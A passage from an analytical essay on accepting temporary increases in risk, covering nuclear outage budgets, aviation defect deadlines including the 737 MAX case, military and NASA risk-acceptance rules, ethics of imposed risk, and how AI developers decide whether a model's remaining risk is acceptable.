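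Under ONR's draft, an inspector could object to splitting the work into twelve outages on the grounds that the main purpose was to improve a figure, even if each outage met the numerical test. The inspector would still have to find out why the operator had divided the work, because there could be a good reason, such as being able to restore the system every three days if something went wrong.

### Errors in the model

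A budget limits risk reliably only if the estimated rates are accurate. NRC argues that uncertainty in the model has fairly little effect on the results for a longer completion time, because much the same uncertainty affects the risk under the old time limit and under the new one. But while an error that adds the same amount to the rate with the equipment and the rate without it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, an error that multiplies both rates also multiplies the difference. If the model in the example underestimates both rates by a factor of three, the 72-hour repair actually adds 2.2 in a million, more than twice the budget.

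The length and number of outages are also uncertain. Operators have records of how long repairs take under the present time limit, but not under the longer one they are requesting. A crew that finishes in two days under a three-day limit might take a week under a two-week limit. The yearly test therefore depends on a guess about future outages, made by the operator that wants the extension.

The NRC acknowledges these weaknesses. It describes its thresholds as approximate and says the models are too uncertain to base decisions on the numbers alone. Its staff also consider safety margins, operating experience and defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident. In practice, an American operator that stays within its risk budget still has to persuade someone that its plan is sound.

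### Where judgement can go wrong

ONR sets yearly risk levels but does not specify how far annualised risk may rise above them, or how long a "limited period" may last. In the draft, the unacceptable region for accidents that kill 100 people or more begins at 1 in 100,000 a year. A week at ten times that level carries a total risk of about 2 in a million, while a year at the same rate carries 1 in 10,000, about fifty times as much. Most people would treat these two cases differently, but the draft leaves that to how an inspector interprets words like "limited".

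If an operator asks to extend a repair for the fourth time because a supplier is late, one inspector might see poor planning and refuse, while another might see bad luck and agree. Neither would clearly be wrong, because ONR has not specified how many extensions are too many. An outsider would find it hard to check either decision. By contrast, anyone with the rates and the repair time can redo NRC's arithmetic in a minute, although checking the rates takes much longer.

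Inspectors who rely on judgement are also easier to pressure. An inspector who refuses a fourth extension has to defend a personal view against a company that may be losing money every day. A fixed numerical limit gives the inspector firmer grounds for refusing. The operator can still adjust its model until the calculated risk meets the limit, but doing so leaves a record of the assumptions it changed.

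### Using a budget for other kinds of work

NRC's budget suits short jobs at a plant that is already fairly safe. It works badly for clearing an old hazard, because emptying a silo takes years, and a job that added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would use up 1 in a million in less than four days. The budget also doesn't account for the danger that the work removes. ONR's approach does account for it, because operators have to compare the risk of decommissioning with the risk of leaving the hazard alone.

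Shutting down a reactor for repairs also carries risk, especially if the broken equipment helps cool the reactor after a shutdown. Operators may need to compare this risk with that of making the repair while the reactor is running, and the NRC lets them use the comparison to support a longer repair without shutting down. But if both options are very risky, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce the risk, rather than use the danger of one option to excuse the other.

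The choice of budget can matter as much as the calculation. The four schedules for the trench at the foot of the dam carried a chance of failure of between 4.7 and 13.6 in a million. Three of them fall within NRC's one-off budget for core damage, which is 10 in a million. The fourth, working one shift from November, exceeds it, and the Bureau of Reclamation also considered that schedule too risky. But a reactor's containment building may keep the radioactive material in after core damage, whereas a breach of the dam would kill 900 people. A breach is therefore closer to a large early release, for which the one-off budget is 1 in a million, and all four schedules exceed that.

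None of the four schedules would fit that smaller budget as planned. (Subtracting the old dam's risk, as NRC's formula requires, would lower the figures somewhat.) If the chance of pump failure fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, two shifts from July would fit, at about 0.5 in a million, but one shift from November would still be too risky, at about 1.5 in a million. The tighter budget would encourage the builders to improve the pumps and work in summer, while the looser one would let them start in July without improving the pumps.

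## Continuing to operate until a known defect is fixed

Regulators let aircraft with known dangerous defects carry passengers for weeks or months while engineers design a repair, make the parts and fit them, even though airlines could nearly always ground the aircraft instead. European and US regulators have each developed a method for deciding how long such flights may continue.

### The European table

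The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its method in guidance numbered GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), which accompanies Part 21, the European rules on aircraft design and production. The starting point is a target for large airliners of no more than one catastrophic accident from technical causes in every 10 million flight hours. EASA sets aside a quarter of that risk for defects that come to light after an aircraft has entered service. It assumes ten such defects in an aircraft's life, so each may use a tenth of the quarter, or 2.5 per cent of the aircraft's lifetime risk. For an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours, the calculation is

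lifetime risk = 60,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.006

allowance for one defect = 0.006 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.00015

The permitted flying time is the allowance divided by the accident rate that the defect causes. The calendar times assume 3,000 flying hours a year.

| Accidents caused per million flight hours | Permitted flight hours | Calendar time | Rate × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3,750 | 15 months | 0.00015 |
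| 0.05 | 3,000 | 12 months | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 6 months | 0.00015 |
| 0.2 | 750 | 3 months | 0.00015 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 6 weeks | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 150 | 3 weeks | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 15 | Return to base | 0.00015 |

The product is the same in every row, so the table works much like the NRC's budget for reactor outages. Some aircraft may wait longer for repair if others are repaired sooner, because the hours are a fleet average.

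A budget does not limit the accident rate, so EASA also caps the rate at 2 accidents per million flight hours, 20 times the target. Above the cap, airlines should ground the aircraft, except perhaps for a special flight home without passengers, which explains the last row of the table.

An allowance for each aircraft also doesn't limit the risk across the fleet, which grows with the number of aircraft. If a defect used up the full allowance on every affected aircraft, the chance of an accident would be 1.5 per cent among 100 aircraft and roughly 15 per cent among 1,000. EASA limits the chance for the whole affected fleet to 10 per cent, which shortens the permitted time once a defect affects more than about 670 aircraft.

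The table assumes that every hour of flying with the defect is equally dangerous, as the slides in AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* point out. That is wrong for parts that wear out, because each hour is more dangerous than the one before. For fatigue cracks in aluminium, the US regulator's standard formula implies that doubling an aircraft's age multiplies the chance of accident-sized damage by about 16, as long as the chance is small.

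The failure rate may also be hard to know. If a fault stays hidden until someone inspects the part, the only data may come from occasional checks. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* says that engineers should assess such failures conservatively, which shortens the time they can allow for a fix.

### How the FAA sets a deadline

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many deaths to expect across the whole fleet. The FAA issued the first TARAM handbook in 2011 and published a draft replacement, the *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, for comment in 2025. The details below come from the draft.

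For a defect that is equally likely to appear at any time, the formula is

fleet risk = defects per flight hour × flight hours per aircraft per day × days × number of aircraft × chance that the defect causes an accident × share of people on board who die × people on board

The share who die comes from past accidents of the same kind and includes people on the ground, so it can be more than 1. A second formula gives the risk to one passenger in each hour of flight:

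individual risk = defects per flight hour × chance that the defect causes an accident × share of people on board who die

The FAA compares the results with these guidelines.

| Measure | Guideline | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life | 3 | Deciding whether the defect is a safety issue |
| Individual risk over the same period | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same |
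| Expected deaths before the repair is complete | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident | Setting the deadline |
| Individual risk before the repair is complete | 1 in a million per flight hour | Considering urgent action and keeping passenger flights to a minimum |
| Individual risk before the repair is complete | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Ending passenger flights altogether |

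For aircraft that hold fewer than 150 people, the FAA ignores the number on board and uses a limit of 0.02 accidents, with each accident weighted by the share of people on board who die. If the FAA counted the number on board, small aircraft could crash more often than large ones before anyone had to repair them.

Suppose that 300 aircraft with 180 people on board each fly ten hours a day. A valve fails once in 100,000 flight hours, 1 failure in 500 causes a crash, and a crash kills 90 per cent of those on board. The expected number of deaths is then 0.0097 a day, which adds up to 3 after about 309 days. That is the deadline for designing the repair, issuing the order, making the parts and fitting them. If the valve had already caused a catastrophic accident, the deadline would be 103 days.

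With 600 aircraft, the times would halve. The European allowance for the same valve would be 7,500 hours, or just over two years, whether the fleet had 300 aircraft or 600. The American method is therefore stricter for large fleets, although its absolute limit for a single flight is about five times as high as the European cap.

The limits on individual risk protect passengers when only a few aircraft have the defect. If a single aircraft flew ten hours a day with 180 people and an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, it would take 167 days to reach 3 expected deaths. The fleet guideline would allow the aircraft to keep flying until then, but the individual limit would ground it immediately.

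The FAA describes 3 deaths as a maximum rather than a target, and wants repairs as soon as reasonably practical. The guidelines are not binding. The Corrective Action Review Board makes the decision and may consider other factors.

### The 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The fullest official account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, often in the tone of a prosecutor, but it quotes many internal documents.

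The first response was a bulletin with instructions for pilots, which Boeing sent to airlines on 6 November. The FAA made similar instructions compulsory the next day in an emergency airworthiness directive. If the tail's stabilizer moved without a command, crews were to follow an existing checklist and switch off the system that moves it. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

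On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". On 3 December FAA staff completed a TARAM analysis, which the review board in Seattle considered on 11 December. The staff estimated that without a fix there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life, even with the directive in force. They now expected the fix by July 2019.

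The analysis assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years, and that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every hundred on board. Good Morning America reported a fleet life of about 45 years. Both figures could be right if each aircraft flew for 30 years and Boeing built them over 15, but neither account explains the difference.

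The FAA let the MAX keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS again pushed the nose down, and everyone on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. A fix had been promised in six weeks, but the fleet was still grounded when the committee published its report 22 months after that promise.

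### What 15 crashes meant for the next seven months

The estimate of 15 crashes covers a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flies for 30 years, that is about 1 crash per 10,000 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft flying for one year). At 3,000 hours a year, the rate is 0.035 accidents per million flight hours. Under the European table, the fleet could keep flying at that accident rate for about 17 months, more than twice as long as Boeing was expected to need.

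The FAA's own guidelines are stricter. With 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July, the estimated chance of another crash would have been about 2 per cent, and the expected number of deaths about 4. That is more than the 3 deaths allowed by the 2025 draft, and four times the guideline of 1 for preventing a second catastrophic accident. Expected deaths would have reached 1 around the start of February 2019, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash.

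The accident record suggested a much higher risk than the FAA's analysis did. About 240 aircraft were in service at the time of the first crash, and the model had been flying for less than two years, so the fleet had completed fewer than 480 aircraft-years. At the rate in the FAA's analysis, that much flying would produce about 0.05 crashes. One crash had happened, which suggests a rate at least 20 times as high. At that rate, the European table would have allowed less than four weeks.

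Anyone who accepted the FAA's estimate had to believe either that Lion Air had been extremely unlucky or that a written reminder to pilots had removed most of the danger. A single accident is weak evidence of a rate, and the directive was supposed to make later flights safer. Still, in the draft handbook, the FAA tells its engineers always to check their results against past accidents.

### The assumed pilot response

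The estimated number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots who fail to respond. With a share of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the same analysis would have predicted more than 150 crashes, and 350 aircraft would have reached 3 expected deaths in about 16 days.

There were good reasons to doubt the 1 in 100 figure. The analysts in December knew that a crew had just failed in a real aircraft. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had also taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, so the analysts probably did not know of it, and one slow pilot does not establish a failure rate.

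A real failure was also harder to recognise than it appeared from the checklist. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not accounted for the many alarms that a bad sensor sets off at once. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that this slowed the pilots' diagnosis. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

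### Who saw the analysis, and what could have ended the permission

The review board in Seattle saw the analysis, but the committee could not establish who else did. The FAA refused to say which of its senior managers had known about it. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, two months after the board met, he had told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Even a poor estimate might have led to harder questions if someone with the authority to ground the fleet had seen it.

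The committee's account gives an expected date for the software but no condition for ending the permission sooner. When the fix slipped from January to July, nobody had to justify the extra six months to passengers or an outside body. The fleet grew by about 60 per cent in the meantime, which raised the total risk even if each flight was no more dangerous.

A better permission could have expired in mid-January, when Boeing had said the software would be ready. It could also have ended if MCAS activated by mistake on another flight, or if ordinary airline crews failed a simulator test of the procedure. That test would have taken days rather than months and replaced the most important guess in the analysis with a measurement.

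### The FAA's defence

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, told the committee that the agency relies on data and that no number of accidents is acceptable. He also said that in late 2018 the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but his later written answers weaken that claim. He wrote that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the time it issued the directive, it had already decided Boeing must change the design.

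Dickson defended leaving out the name MCAS, arguing that an unfamiliar term could confuse a crew in an emergency. He thought pilots mainly needed to recognise a runaway stabilizer, whatever had caused it. This is reasonable advice for someone with seconds to act, but it does not explain why pilots could not learn about the system beforehand.

Bahrami offered a broader defence, saying that the FAA had used TARAM correctly, that the directive was only a temporary measure, and that work on new software had begun immediately after the first crash. He also argued that aircraft designers rely on pilots to deal with many kinds of failure because "pilots are part of the system". Airliners could hardly fly if regulators did not count on crews' skill. But the more a safety case relies on a human response, the more evidence it needs that people can respond that way under pressure, and the FAA had little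 such evidence.

### Grounding as the safer option

Unlike the owner of a decaying silo, an airline can remove the danger a defect poses to its passengers by grounding the aircraft. Some passengers may drive instead, which is more dangerous per mile than flying, but most will take another flight. So when a regulator or manufacturer says that the risk of continuing to fly "cannot be reduced", it can only mean that stopping would cost too much.

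If preventing a death is worth $10 million, then on the FAA's December estimate, grounding the MAX would have prevented harm worth about $550 per aircraft per day. Parking a new airliner almost certainly costs more than that, and probably more than the $5,500 a day that a disproportion factor of 10 would require spending. The accident record suggested a rate 20 times the FAA's estimate, which would raise the benefit to about $11,000 a day and the required spending to $110,000. The case for grounding therefore depended almost entirely on whether the FAA believed its estimate.

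In such a case, mistakenly grounding a fleet is much easier to correct than mistakenly letting it fly. If the FAA had grounded the fleet in December and simulator tests had then gone well, airlines would have lost a few weeks' income. That is a good reason to ground a fleet by default after a fatal crash and ask for evidence before flights resume.

The FAA also had options between grounding the fleet and letting it grow. If Boeing had stopped deliveries until the software was ready, nearly two-fifths of the aircraft flying in March 2019 would not have been in service. Airlines already had other aircraft and schedules built around them, so flights on newly delivered aircraft were probably the least expensive to give up. The FAA could also have required simulator training, though a shortage of simulators would have forced some airlines to park aircraft while their pilots waited for training.

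### Changes since 2020

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by an expert committee, found that neither the 2011 handbook nor the FAA order behind it explained how uncertainty should affect a decision. The committee wanted each estimate to include a range. It also learned that the FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert, and recommended that the agency appoint several within six months and update the handbook.

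The FAA published its draft handbook and a related policy statement in March 2025. MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts, predicted in *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) that the drafts would also influence FAA decisions on other products.

The draft partly addresses the criticism about uncertainty. When engineers must rely on judgement, the FAA recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values, particularly if the uncertainty is large, an accident would be severe, or the result is more than two-thirds of a guideline. The draft lists human reliability among the inputs to vary, which would have covered the assumption about MAX pilots.

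The FAA also tells engineers not to make estimates deliberately pessimistic, because exaggerating one danger can draw money and staff away from a worse one. That reasoning makes sense for ranking hundreds of defects, but it is less convincing when deciding whether a fleet should fly the day after a fatal crash.

The draft still leaves the hardest decision to the board, which is what to do when the low estimate is close to the guideline and the high one is far above it. The MAX analysis assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail, which implied about 4 deaths by July 2019. Assuming 1 in 10 would have implied about 40. The FAA asks the board to consider how much confidence it has in such figures, but gives no rule for this case.

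## Who must accept the risk

The Bureau of Reclamation does not let the designer of a dam repair decide alone how much extra danger is acceptable, even though the designer probably knows most about it. It advises designers to consult decision-makers even on questions that look purely technical, such as how large a flood a cofferdam should withstand. If the work lasts two years, a cofferdam built for a flood with a 1 in 10 chance of occurring each year has a 19 per cent chance of flooding, compared with 4 per cent for one built for a 1 in 50 flood. A hydrologist can calculate both figures, but someone else has to decide whether the lower risk is worth the extra money.

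Accepting a temporary rise in risk involves five roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. Someone estimates the risk, someone controls it and answers for any harm as its owner, and someone has the authority to accept it by deciding that work may go ahead with the danger that remains. A regulator may also have to permit the work. The people who will be harmed if it goes wrong have the fifth role. Accepting a risk makes none of them safer, so *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) does not count it as risk mitigation.

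### Sending larger risks to more senior people

In the US armed forces, the size of a risk determines who decides whether to accept it. They follow an equipment safety standard called MIL-STD-882E, whose current version is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Engineers grade each hazard by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is over the life of the system. A hazard that could kill one person is enough for the worst grade of harm, "catastrophic". A matrix converts the two grades into one of four risk levels.

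Department of Defense instructions then specify who may accept a risk at each level. The U.S. Air Force (2015) quotes the following authorities from the 2015 instruction. The probabilities are those the standard suggests for a hazard that could kill.

| Risk level | Lifetime chance of a fatal accident | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 1,000 or more | Component acquisition executive, the senior official for buying equipment in each service |
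| Serious | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium | Below 1 in a million | Program manager |
| Low | Not used for fatal accidents | Program manager |

Under the standard quoted in AcqNotes' *Accept risk and document*, the right official must accept a risk before anyone faces it, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system. If the risk is high or serious, a representative of the equipment's users must agree before the official accepts it. The U.S. Air Force (2023) also requires one of its centres to keep a database of the risks that the two senior officials have accepted. Officers change posts every few years, so without such a record a new manager might not know what a predecessor had accepted.

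Senior officials can find money, delay a programme or cancel it, while a program manager may not be able to do any of these. They also have less to lose if one project is late. But they know less about the equipment and have many papers to sign, so they may approve whatever their staff recommend.

People can also influence who decides by how they describe the hazard. Suppose a vehicle has a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal fire over its life. That is a high risk, so the acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it. If engineers instead list four separate causes of fire, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, they have four serious risks. The decision then passes to the less senior program executive officer, even though the vehicle is no safer.

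The grades are also coarse. All four schedules for the trench at the foot of the dam would count as serious, and the grade would be the same whether a failure killed one person or 900.

Duration affects the risk level only by changing the total probability of an accident. Suppose a fault raises the chance of a fatal accident to 1 in 1,000 a year. Over two weeks, the total is about 1 in 26,000, which is a serious risk. Over a year, it reaches 1 in 1,000, which is a high risk. A program executive officer has the authority to accept the serious risk but not the high one. An acceptance should therefore have an end date, so that if the danger lasts longer than planned, the decision goes to someone with the authority to accept the larger total risk.

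Under the US Army's Pamphlet 385-30, *Risk Management*, the longer a risk of a given level will last, the more senior the person who must accept it. This suits military work, where a commander may have minutes to decide about a danger that lasts an hour, but usually has time to ask a superior about one that will last for months. The Army later brought the pamphlet's process into its main safety regulation, *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program*. Its forces in Europe have their own matrix for finding the right decision-maker, and a second one that matches civilian grades to military ranks (U.S. Army, 2019).

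A similar approach would help with the delays in dam and nuclear projects. A site manager could accept a two-day overrun, but the board would decide on a third extension. The operator would also have a reason to finish on time, because it would have to justify each extension to someone harder to persuade.

### Consent and disagreement at NASA

Even a senior official who accepts a risk to other people's lives should have their consent, and NASA, the US space agency, has long asked for it. Under a policy that it adopted in 2008 and has since replaced, NASA required formal consent from "the actual risk taker" and from someone in that person's chain of supervisors. A safety official also had to confirm that the risk was acceptable. NASA's rules for spaceflight projects, NPR 7120.5, have similarly required the crew or their official spokesperson to consent to the risk, independent specialists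 to concur, and the manager responsible for the project to accept it.

NASA's current policy (2022) is broader and, in one respect, weaker. It covers the public, NASA's staff, property and the environment, and calls for the consent of an "authorized official" who represents whoever could be harmed. NASA does not need separate consent if following the relevant standards or policy already establishes it. Employees can still refuse any task that exposes them to what they consider an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, and supervisors can stop work on the same grounds.

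People living near a launch site cannot refuse the risk as an astronaut can refuse to fly. A NASA centre director may authorise, or consent to, exposing the public near the centre to danger, unless the decision belongs to another federal body. Larger decisions go to NASA's Administrator, who answers to the president. So the agency that wants to launch the rocket may also consent to the risk on behalf of the people nearby, although it answers to an elected government.

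NASA has an internal check on such decisions. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003, killing all seven astronauts, the accident investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the present system to that recommendation. The system has three branches, for engineering, safety and health, whose specialists oversee projects without reporting to the project's managers. The principle, according to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, is that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

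Before NASA accepts a significant safety risk, these specialists must say whether they agree. They check whether the technical case is good enough and whether the person accepting the risk has the authority to do so. The second check would catch the program executive officer whose two weeks had turned into a year.

NASA protects this independence in its health branch. Under a directive from NASA (2025), funding for health specialists does not come from the programmes they oversee, so a manager cannot cut the budget to remove a doctor who raises objections. Health officers attached to a programme may make a decision themselves if it leaves the risk unchanged or reduces it, provided that they inform their superiors. They may not approve an increase themselves. This simple rule suits any temporary rise in risk, because it lets staff fix small problems quickly and still sends every increase to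 someone more senior.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can ask for a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* describe this as a disagreement that the objector asks NASA to record and resolve, and that is important enough for higher management to review. If managers at one level cannot settle it, it can go up as far as the Administrator. Senior managers must review the problem, but they may still overrule the objector. Refusing to do the work is stronger in one way, because it keeps the employee out of danger, but the work may continue with somebody else.

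The quality of consent also varies. An astronaut has trained for years, understands the vehicle well and wants to fly, but can feel pressure to accept a mission because refusing may mean losing the seat to a colleague. The National Academies, in their ethical framework for long spaceflights, say that NASA still has obligations to astronauts who volunteer. They want NASA to provide lifelong health care and screening, and to tolerate some differences in risk between groups so that more people have a fair chance to fly. Otherwise, if a dose of radiation caused slightly more cancers in women on average, NASA could use that as a reason to send only men.

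Consent therefore does not replace the search for a safer method. For example, NASA could not justify leaving out a £10 part by finding someone willing to fly without it.

### What a regulator's permission leaves unchanged

Under British law, an operator remains responsible for the risk of a job after the regulator has approved it. When ONR permits a job at Sellafield, it has judged the operator's case good enough for the work to go ahead, but the operator must still reduce the risk to ALARP and can be prosecuted if it fails to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes the same position in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), under which a licence holder cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety.

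The main advantage of leaving responsibility with the operator is that it has to keep looking for danger after it receives permission. Its staff are on site every day and may find a crack or a bad assumption that no inspector could have known about. If permission transferred responsibility to the regulator, they would have less reason to look, and the regulator would have to know each plant as well as its operator does.

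Under this arrangement, the operator accepts the risk for itself and ONR decides whether the operator has met the law, but neither speaks for the neighbours. HSE's tolerability limits partly make up for this, because a public body published them and they apply to everyone equally. But the limits don't determine whether a particular town should bear a particular danger for the country's benefit, which is closer to the decisions about national interest that ONR said it could not make.

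When responsibilities overlap, each organisation can assume that the other has dealt with the danger. After the first 737 MAX crash, a system like the military one would at least have required a named FAA official to accept in writing the estimate of 15 more crashes. That official would have had a strong personal reason to ask how the analysts had arrived at the estimate, although signing would not have improved it.

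### People who have no say

Most people who live below a dam or near a nuclear site never formally consent to the risk. Philosophers have offered several accounts of when others may impose it on them.

The simplest rule is that nobody may endanger other people without their consent. This explains why a fairly large risk to a willing test pilot can seem less troubling than a tiny one to a stranger who hasn't agreed to it. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, 2012) calls the main objection the problem of paralysis. Nearly everything people do creates some risk for somebody else, so a strict right to refuse would stop nearly everything. For example, a driver would need permission from every pedestrian on the route.

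The dam example shows how easily such a rule leads to deadlock. Suppose each of the 900 residents has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to the repair, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is 0.99^900, or about 1 in 8,500. One refusal would also leave the other 899 living below the unrepaired dam, a risk they may never have agreed to either.

Weaker forms of consent avoid the deadlock but are less convincing. The residents could vote, but a majority might accept a danger that falls mostly on the few families closest to the dam. An official could consent for them, as at NASA. An owner could argue that people accept the danger by choosing to live there, but many may not know about it or be able to afford to move. Or planners could ask what well-informed residents would agree to. That question is useful, but the planners answer it themselves and are likely to imagine residents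 who agree with them.

Cost-benefit analysis does not require consent, so it avoids the deadlock that a consent requirement can create. Hayenhjelm and Wolff object that it also leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looks for a position between the two. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then allows an exception if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this test, because a pedestrian endangered by other people's cars also benefits from deliveries and ambulances, and may drive on other days. The benefit has to reach the person at risk, so a gain to society as a whole is not enough.

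On this view, the dam repair is easier to justify to residents who will stay long enough to benefit than to a family about to move away. A new dam that supplies a distant city is even harder to justify to the people in the valley below it, unless they get something comparable in return, such as flood protection or power from the city's other plants.

The weak point of Hansson's test is deciding what belongs to the "system". If the system includes the whole economy, almost any company can claim that everyone gains from its activities. If it includes only one project, many useful projects fail the test because somebody loses slightly. The test works best when the exchange is specific enough to check who faces the danger, what they get, and whether others take a similar share of risk for their benefit.

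An owner can also pay the people it endangers, either before the work or after an accident. Payment after an accident goes only to people who suffer harm, and it gives the owner a reason to be careful if it can afford to pay. If a company worth £10 billion causes £1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most 1 per cent. Its shareholders would lose no more than in a disaster a hundred times smaller, so the threat of paying does little to discourage the largest risks.

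In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson suggest checking how far three groups overlap: the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. A climber who chooses a dangerous route belongs to all three. The most worrying case is when the people who decide also benefit, while others face the danger and have no influence over the decision or the benefits. A project with this structure can still be acceptable, but its decision-makers have an interest in low estimates of the risk, so somebody else needs to check those estimates.

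### The developer of an AI model

AI developers come close to that arrangement. Their staff test a new model and estimate how dangerous it is, their executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company earns the revenue. If the model helps someone carry out a biological attack or gets out of its developer's control, many of the victims could be people who never used it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company says it meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It covers severe harms, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by capability. A model is in the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company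 then judges whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. If that risk is too high, it does not deploy the model unless it adds enough protection.

OpenAI does not give a maximum probability for these harms. HSE proposed a numerical limit for large accidents, which an outsider could compare with an estimate and dispute. OpenAI's tiers are based on what a model can do, so they show when stronger safeguards are needed but not how much risk the company will accept once those safeguards are in place. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse, because nobody has decades of accident records for such models and a precise figure might be mostly guesswork. But without a figure, a great deal is left to the judgement of whoever decides.

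The governance framework does not name the person who must accept the risk. It says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved", and refers readers to OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework for details. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The foundation controls the company and owns part of it, so it gains financially if the company does well.

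OpenAI also has to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It takes advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate" but doesn't promise to get their agreement. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. None of these people represents the public the way an astronaut's spokesperson represents the crew.

Anthropic's arrangements in 2025 were similar. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no shares in the company and can appoint directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left the decision to an "appropriate corporate governance body", which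 had to find the safety case adequate before a model with certain dangerous capabilities went into general use. A committee brings in more points of view than one executive, but it can make it harder to tell who accepted the risk.

| Role | Emptying the silo at Sellafield | A crewed NASA flight | A new model at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the risk | Sellafield Ltd, with checks by ONR | Project engineers, with checks by technical authorities | OpenAI's staff, sometimes with outside testers |
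| Owns it | Sellafield Ltd | The project's managers | OpenAI |
| Accepts it | Sellafield Ltd | Senior NASA managers, with the crew's consent | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Permits the work | ONR | NASA, for flights it runs itself | No regulator has to approve it first |
| Faces the danger | Workers and neighbours, now and later | Mainly the crew | Users and the public in many countries |

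NASA, like an AI company, fills most of the roles in its column. But the people in most danger on a NASA flight can refuse to go, and the specialists who check the estimate have a separate budget and can raise concerns with the agency's leaders. At Sellafield, a public regulator can stop the work. Members of the public have no comparable protection before an AI company deploys a model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but only after it has reached the market.

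The same problem arises when a company decides whether work it stopped for safety reasons can restart. OpenAI must make this decision about the training it paused in September 2026, and its executives will judge whether their own new safeguards are good enough.

Outside auditors could improve the estimates. An Illinois law provides for them, and so does the accord that six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

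An audit's value depends on what the company asks the auditor to check. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own policy would pass a company that carefully followed a weak one. A more useful audit would repeat some of the tests, question the assumptions and report on whether the safeguards work. Auditors also need some protection from their clients. If the company chooses them, pays them and can replace them, they have a reason to be lenient. NASA tried to avoid this problem by paying for its health specialists separately.

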